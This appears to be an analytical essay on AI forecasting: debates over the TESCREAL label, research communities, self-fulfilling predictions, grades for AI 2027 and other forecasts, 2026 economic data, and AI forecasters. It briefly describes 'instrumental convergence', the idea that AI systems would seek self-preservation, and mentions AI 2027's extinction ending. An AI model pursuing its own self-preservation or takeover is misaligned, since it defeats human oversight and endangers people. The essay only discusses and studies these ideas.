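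Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that people with opposite views about AI often share assumptions that outsiders don't. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delay will cost lives. Yet both believe that AI will largely determine the future and that human minds are not unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look very similar to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. (Andreessen even described himself as a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, as Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports.)

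But Brennan objects to treating everyone who holds one of these beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle other planets. *AI discourse analyzed*, which used AI to sort about 740 influential social media accounts by their views, also found several distinct groups, including a "pragmatic safety establishment" and a group of people who think catastrophe is likely.

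Torres worries mainly that people who count trillions of future lives could justify almost any harm to people alive today. Brennan replies that most people who work on AI risk expect dangerous AI within decades, so they don't need trillions of future lives to justify their concern. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is factual, because someone who believes AI could kill everyone within 30 years will worry more about AI than about climate change, whatever their philosophy. Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on philosophical conclusions that most philosophers only discuss, and that the danger comes from this.

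In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres narrows the label to people who believe we ought to create a posthuman species. This answers the complaint about effective altruists who don't believe that, but it makes the number of people who hold the belief much more important. Torres says nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist but doesn't give a count.

The thesis is useful as a history of why certain people started thinking about superintelligence before most others. It can't show that their predictions are wrong, because a belief with disreputable origins can still be true. The claim about present-day prejudice needs separate evidence, such as a comparison of the attitudes of people working on AGI with those of people in similar jobs elsewhere.

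### Communities that expect little

Selection, deference and incentives affect people with modest expectations too. Economists who specialise in growth mostly study periods when it was steady. This helps them understand how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies, but it may also lead them to underestimate the chance of a sharp break with the past.

The Penn Wharton and OECD estimates both build on Acemoglu's method, so the three estimates amount to much less than three independent findings. The same is true of three forecasts from the Open Philanthropy group.

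Established institutions also have reasons to stay close to the consensus. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". If an official forecaster wrongly predicts ordinary growth, many others will have made the same mistake, but one who wrongly predicts 15% growth will have to explain the error alone. Scholars who have built careers studying AI's present harms could also lose grants and attention if funders decide that superintelligence matters more.

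AI ethics researchers, who mostly study harms such as biased software, collaborate within their own field almost as much as safety researchers do. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

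The two fields are only partly separate, since 51% of authors with at least two papers in the sample had published work that used terms from both. But the sample leaves out forum posts, where safety researchers do much of their arguing, so it may understate how closed that community is.

Many sceptical AI researchers also know little about the arguments they reject. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience or training in AI and found that 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. The least concerned people knew the least about such ideas, while the most concerned were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning.

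Field suggests that explaining these ideas clearly would help people communicate about AI safety. But the survey can't show whether learning about the ideas makes people worried or whether worried people look them up. Someone can also reject an argument without knowing its technical name. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied. About ten of those who replied were safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship Field belonged to.

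### Forecasts that change the future

Expectations can also change the events they describe. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) argues that promises give new technologies much of their momentum, especially before there is a product to sell. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of studies on this theme. Sociologists in this field treat a prediction as a kind of action that attracts money and allies, guides what people work on, and makes it embarrassing for a company to be left out.

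Moore's Law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular rate. Sarma and colleagues recount that the chip industry then planned around that rate, and every firm knew it would fall behind if it missed the target. Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

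Two conflicting forecasts can each be correct if people believe it. Suppose AGI by 2035 is 10% likely if investors spend little and 30% likely if they spend heavily, and they will spend heavily only if they think the chance is above 20%. If everyone believes a forecast of 10%, investors spend little and the forecast is correct. A forecast of 30% would also be correct if everyone believed it, because investors would then spend heavily. But no forecast in this example could raise the chance above 30%.

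This account fits AI investment best in its early years. DeepMind had nothing to sell when Thiel invested, so his investment was based on expectations. Warning people about a powerful technology can also promote it by drawing attention to its power. Yudkowsky, who now thinks that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone, helped run the conference that Torres credits for Thiel's investment.

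Expectations explain less of the investment made after ChatGPT reached 100 million users, because investors could then judge AI companies partly by how people used their products. Investors still relied on expectations when they paid for data centres far larger than current customers needed, and those data centres make more capable AI more likely. A forecaster who cites rising investment as evidence for AGI may be counting other people's forecasts as new evidence.

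### The race with China and AI 2027's readers

Talk of a race can be self-fulfilling in the same way. If American officials expect China to build superintelligence as fast as it can, they have a reason to build it first, and Chinese officials can then point to American plans as a reason to hurry. The prediction matters most if each government would prefer to hold back but doubts that the other will, and it makes no difference if both would race anyway.

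Ahmed has argued that AI safety encourages such thinking. The summary of the podcast episode *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* describes a community that keeps renewing its own sense of urgency and draws heavily on American hostility to China. The criticism about China fits some writers, including Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States to stay ahead, but not Yudkowsky, who has called for a treaty to restrict AI development in every country. The leaders at the 2026 summit listed US-China relations among the areas that most need more funding, which could mean funding for either diplomacy or competition.

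The rivalry also has other causes. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and more than two years before *AI 2027*.

In May 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told Ross Douthat, a *New York Times* columnist, that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause AI if it became dangerous, Vance said he did not know, partly because China might not pause. Two months later the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*.

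*AI 2027* depicts a race ending in human extinction and a slowdown ending well, which seems intended as a warning against racing. The scenario had powerful readers, but the government did not draw that lesson. This isn't evidence that *AI 2027* made the race worse, because the administration already wanted to compete with China.

Policy researchers have also paid close attention to the scenario. Sarma and colleagues discuss it in their RAND study, and thank both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, one of the best-known advocates of the normal technology view, for their feedback. Consulting people who disagree is a sensible precaution, since Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead many of them to make the same mistake.

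*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a more formal remedy, a code of conduct for a small community with outsized influence on policy. The code would require researchers to share their work publicly and disclose how they tried to find faults in it, so that people outside the community could check claims its members currently accept on trust.

### After a false alarm

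A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary. If *AI 2027* persuades American companies to protect their models better and China never steals one, that part of the story will look like a failed prediction.

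Other alarms turn out to be wrong. Brown describes biotechnology as swinging between hype and disappointment. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. The company released it nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and critics have mocked the decision ever since.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, how much credibility the forecaster should lose depends on the probability they gave. Suppose a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be accurate or to be warning about imaginary dangers. The forecaster gives five independent disasters a 10% chance each, and none happens. If the forecaster is accurate, the probability of that result is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so the listener's confidence in them should fall only from 50% to 37%. If the forecaster had instead given a single disaster a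 90% chance and it had not happened, the listener's confidence should have fallen to 9%.

Most people remember a forecast's warning but not the probability attached to it. This is a particular problem for *AI 2027*, whose title names a single year. By late 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his estimate to around 2030. Sarma and colleagues regard such revisions as healthy because they show a forecaster responding to evidence, but a less sympathetic reader may think the forecaster is just pushing back the date of doomsday.

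If officials treat AI safety as a single community, they may also trust all its members less after one of them confidently raises a false alarm. That is partly reasonable when the members all followed the same few thinkers, but it is unfair to anyone who independently reached a different conclusion.

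## How earlier expectations have fared

Since the 1950s, people have predicted that machines would soon match human intelligence, and many of the dates they gave have passed. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave AI its name, suggested that a carefully chosen group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

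Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). The most common prediction was that it was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts and to earlier ones that had already proved wrong.

The repeated failure of predicted dates for AGI is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident about a date. It is much weaker evidence that AGI is far off, because these predictions would have failed by now whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130.

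Recent forecasts are easier to judge because many specify a test score or a sum of money. Surveyed forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's capabilities. Their forecasts of social effects have been more accurate so far, mainly because most forecasters expected little to change by now.

### Capability since 2025

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but several were still too low.

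| Question | Typical forecast | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 6 hours | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | – | 5.7% |
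| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |

These five misses have causes in common. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. On a steady trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who sees a two-point gain and expects another will soon guess far too low.

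Todd chose which forecasts to examine and graded his own. Some came from a March 2025 article in which he argued that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. By his own judgement, about three of its numbers were on track and three or four were too slow, though he admits that they weren't formal forecasts. Critics had said the article repeated company hype, so he had a reason to want to find it too cautious. His formal forecasts for the LEAP panel are better evidence, because the panel recorded everyone's answers in advance. He also reports his failures, and thinks his median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

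He found that things company leaders expected in six months took between six and 18 months, and he calls their forecasts only a little too optimistic. That is generous, because a firm that planned its hiring around such a forecast could be off by a year.

A different selection of forecasts gives almost the opposite result. The blogger jessicata collects striking public predictions about AI each year and grades them later. Most of those about 2025 had expected too much. For example, one person thought an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. As jessicata points out, people who make bold claims about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive. Todd's comparison, in which the typical forecaster expected slower progress than occurred, relies more on surveys, which also include cautious people.

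In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. After the six months had passed, jessicata's yearly review of predictions marked this one false. A commenter replied that Amodei might have meant lines of code, which is a poor measure of useful work. Someone else linked to an evaluation that found the claim false by that measure even at Anthropic. The commenter responded that firms writing more routine software might use AI more than Anthropic does, but still thought Amodei was probably wrong. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so Amodei was right about the direction of change, though his date was too early. He also didn't make clear whose code he meant or how to count it.

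The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054, and he himself gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in November 2026.

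Some people had expected this. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted in 2025 that AI would soon produce world-class mathematicians, a prediction Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Marcus was more accurate when he predicted that by the end of 2025 no single AI system would manage more than four tasks on a list he had helped draw up. Others were too early, including one forecaster on jessicata's list who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

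### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a fairer comparison, because its organisers wrote the questions in 2022 and put them to all participants. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports scores for 38 of the 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

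| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The results surprised both groups, but the experts less so. The experts had given each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how quickly language models improved, so they are closer to one piece of evidence, and the fair ratio may be nearer to 3 to 1.

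The experts' advantage did not extend to other technologies. For 2024, experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and again the experts were further off. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and in AI that expectation happened to be closer to the truth. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

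Individual members of both groups did no better than two very simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no sign that the median was more accurate than extending the trend.

### *AI 2027* so far

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* includes many numbers, partly so that the scenario could be checked later. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), estimated that AI had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months.

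The grade depends heavily on how the authors averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category, so that computing power didn't dominate, and this gave between 58% and 66%.

How well a forecast has fared also depends on what counts as the prediction. The length of programming task that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's original forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in its published graph, which contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the forecast $18 billion. The best model scored 74.5% on a standard programming test by the middle of 2025, below the forecast 85%.

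Todd cites a later estimate by the same authors that puts the pace at 70–90%, up from 65%. AI didn't necessarily speed up by that much, because the new estimate also leaves out some older predictions, including the programming scores that had lagged. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. By September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, compared with $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. An outside reader who tracked 53 of the scenario's claims for a year judged 27 confirmed, ahead or on track and four behind. The other 22 were only emerging or could not be tested yet.

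AI is speeding up AI research much less than the scenario projected, and this is the measure that matters most to its argument. The authors have lowered their estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so the actual speedup at the end of that year was close to the scenario's starting level. The speedup is also the hardest measure to check, because most of the evidence is researchers' opinions of their own productivity, which METR's trial showed can be badly wrong.

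The scenario's political predictions have been less accurate than its technological ones. In it, China combines its AI companies' research in 2026, but there is no sign that this has happened. The leading American companies are up to two months apart, rather than the three to nine months in the scenario.

So far, the grades mostly cover the part of the scenario that extrapolated existing trends. Someone who expected those trends to continue, but doubted that AI research would then accelerate sharply, would have made nearly the same predictions for 2025 and 2026. Good grades for those years are strong evidence against the view that progress was about to stall, but they do little to support the prediction of an intelligence explosion in 2027 or soon after.

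### Growth and productivity in 2026

A hundred billion dollars of revenue is enormous for two young companies but only about 0.1% of world output. This helps explain how AI could beat most forecasts of capability and revenue while having little visible effect on the overall economy.

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Quarterly growth is erratic, so this rise may not be the start of an AI boom. A chart in Courtenay Brown's Axios article *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) shows growth of 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

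Growth over whole years is a better test. *NABE Projects Moderate GDP Growth in 2026 & Slower Inflation* (Moeller, 2025) reports that business economists surveyed in late 2025 expected growth of 2.0% for 2026. Large banks expect 2.6%, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026), so the economists' forecast was too low by that measure. But the NABE report also gives growth of 2.9% in 2023 and 2.8% in 2024, when far fewer firms used AI.

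Spending on AI adds less to GDP than the size of the data-centre boom suggests. If an American company buys $1 billion of imported chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract imports, so GDP does not change. *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), from the economics blog Econbrowser, found that AI investment made a big contribution to growth in the third quarter, but a more modest one after subtracting imports.

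Some of the recent growth in American consumer spending comes from expectations of AI rather than from anything it has done. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites an estimate that about half of the 2% growth in 2025 came from rising share prices, which made shareholders feel richer. Hopes for AI account for part of the rise in share prices. A forecaster who cites strong consumer spending as evidence that AI is already transforming the economy may be mistaking investors' optimism for AI's effects.

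Productivity is closer to what the two camps disagree about. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. Whether this increase looks like an effect of AI depends on what it is compared with.

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
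| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Latest year | 2.4% |

Output per hour grew almost a percentage point faster in the latest year than in the 2010s. If AI had caused all of that improvement, Acemoglu's estimate would already look much too low, but the improvement dates from the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Growth in the latest year was barely above the average since then and close to the average since 1947. Output per hour is also a broader measure than the total factor productivity in Acemoglu's estimate.

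In the same release, workers' share of output is 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. People who expect machines to replace labour would predict a fall, but the share had been declining for years before firms adopted language models.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting society is in office work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, as Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

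The researchers name AI as a possible cause. The losses are in the kind of work that language models do best, and a firm that needs fewer staff can stop replacing people who leave. But in September 2023 only 3.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, so AI can't explain much of the early decline. Other possible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates by then and heavy hiring by many technology firms during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

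AI could still account for a growing part of the gap. To test this, researchers could compare occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates but differ in how much of their work AI can do. If AI is responsible, the two groups should have diverged mainly since 2024.

Most economists do not expect a sudden change soon. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that the typical respondent expected continued growth in the survey of macroeconomists that the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School published in December. Respondents most often expected the next recession to start in 2029 or later, and they considered a collapse in AI spending its likeliest cause. Goldman Sachs's chief US economist, quoted by 凤凰网, does not expect AI's larger effects on employment before 2028.

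### Predictions that have not fallen due

Many people with radical expectations, like those with modest ones, have been right about the economy so far. Todd, who thinks AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility, also expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Matthew Barnett, another forecaster on jessicata's list, expects *AI 2027* to look roughly correct until about 2029 but does not expect American growth above 15% in any year up to then. An economically ordinary 2026 is therefore only weak evidence for modest expectations over radical ones. It is mainly evidence against the few models that predicted an immediate takeoff in growth, such as GATE, whose standard settings give 23% growth for 2027.

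| Prediction | Due | Why it may be hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI that matches Nobel laureates' intellect in most fields | Early 2027 | No agreed test |
| *AI 2027*: a superhuman coder | March 2027 | It may exist only inside a company |
| Taylor G. Lunt: AI does not substantially speed up software projects | End of 2027 | "Substantially" is vague |
| Amodei: American unemployment of 10–20% | May 2030 | An ordinary recession could also raise unemployment |
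| Acemoglu: TFP at most 0.66% higher because of AI | About 2034 | Statistics don't separate AI's contribution |
| Median economist: growth of 3.5% if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | It applies only if progress was rapid |

People are already arguing about what Anthropic's prediction means. One of jessicata's commenters points out that the company described AI that can work through tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, whereas Nobel-winning discoveries take years. Readers in 2027 could therefore disagree about whether the same system fulfills the prediction.

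In *AI 2027*, by July 2027 developers can make a game of 2025 quality in a month. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that they won't be able to, which makes the sceptical case easier to test.

Slow economic growth would not always support the modest view, because it could also be a sign of very large social change. Some economists surveyed for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* thought that rapid AI progress could hold growth back through war, unrest, or large numbers of people stopping work.

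### What short questions say about distant ones

Accuracy on short-range questions has so far not shown whose long-range forecasts to trust, though the tournament's organisers hoped it would. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimated risk were all close to zero, so there was no sign that the best forecasters were either more or less worried. Only 38 questions had been resolved, few of them about AI, so the comparison could have missed a weak link.

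This is less surprising given how well the simple rules did. Suppose that every January from 2000 onwards someone predicted that no pandemic would shut down much of the world economy that year. They would have been right twenty times in a row and then wrong in 2020. Assuming that things will carry on as before earns excellent scores on most short-term questions, but it can't help with the question of whether they will change. Extending a trend has the same weakness if AI research speeds up sharply or investment collapses.

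Short-term questions can still test the steps that lead to a distant outcome. AI's proofs refute one reason for dismissing explosive growth, that AI would never do original mathematics, but they provide very little evidence about another, that hospitals and builders change slowly. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, and one asks whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

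### AI systems as forecasters

Scott Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that by late 2026, AI systems equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. The best are specialised systems from start-ups, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a competition run by the forecasting site Metaculus.

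De Neufville, a forecaster who now works with one of those start-ups, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind, though he compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches because they weren't strict head-to-head tests. He says an AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One system read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia.

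Governments mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how an AI treaty would affect growth. These are harder to score because a forecast never resolves if its condition isn't met. If only one in ten conditions comes true, researchers need a thousand forecasts to score a hundred. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters.

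Even a correct conditional forecast may not show what a policy would do. Growth might be lower in futures with a treaty because a serious accident caused both the treaty and the slump. An AI system could try to allow for this by forecasting growth with and without a treaty under many circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to work through but not for a computer. Nobody can rerun history to check the answers, so the Institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. The real world is much more complicated, but the game may at least show how much less accurate forecasts are on causal questions than on ordinary ones.

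AI systems have also been poor at predicting AI. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some experts told Alexander that this isn't a sign of a problem, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but forecasters have underestimated AI every year. De Neufville thinks AI's great strength in forecasting is that it can base almost every part of a forecast on how often similar things have happened before. An intelligence explosion or an AI catastrophe has no earlier cases to count, so success at forecasting elections and sport gives little reason to trust an AI system's probability for either.
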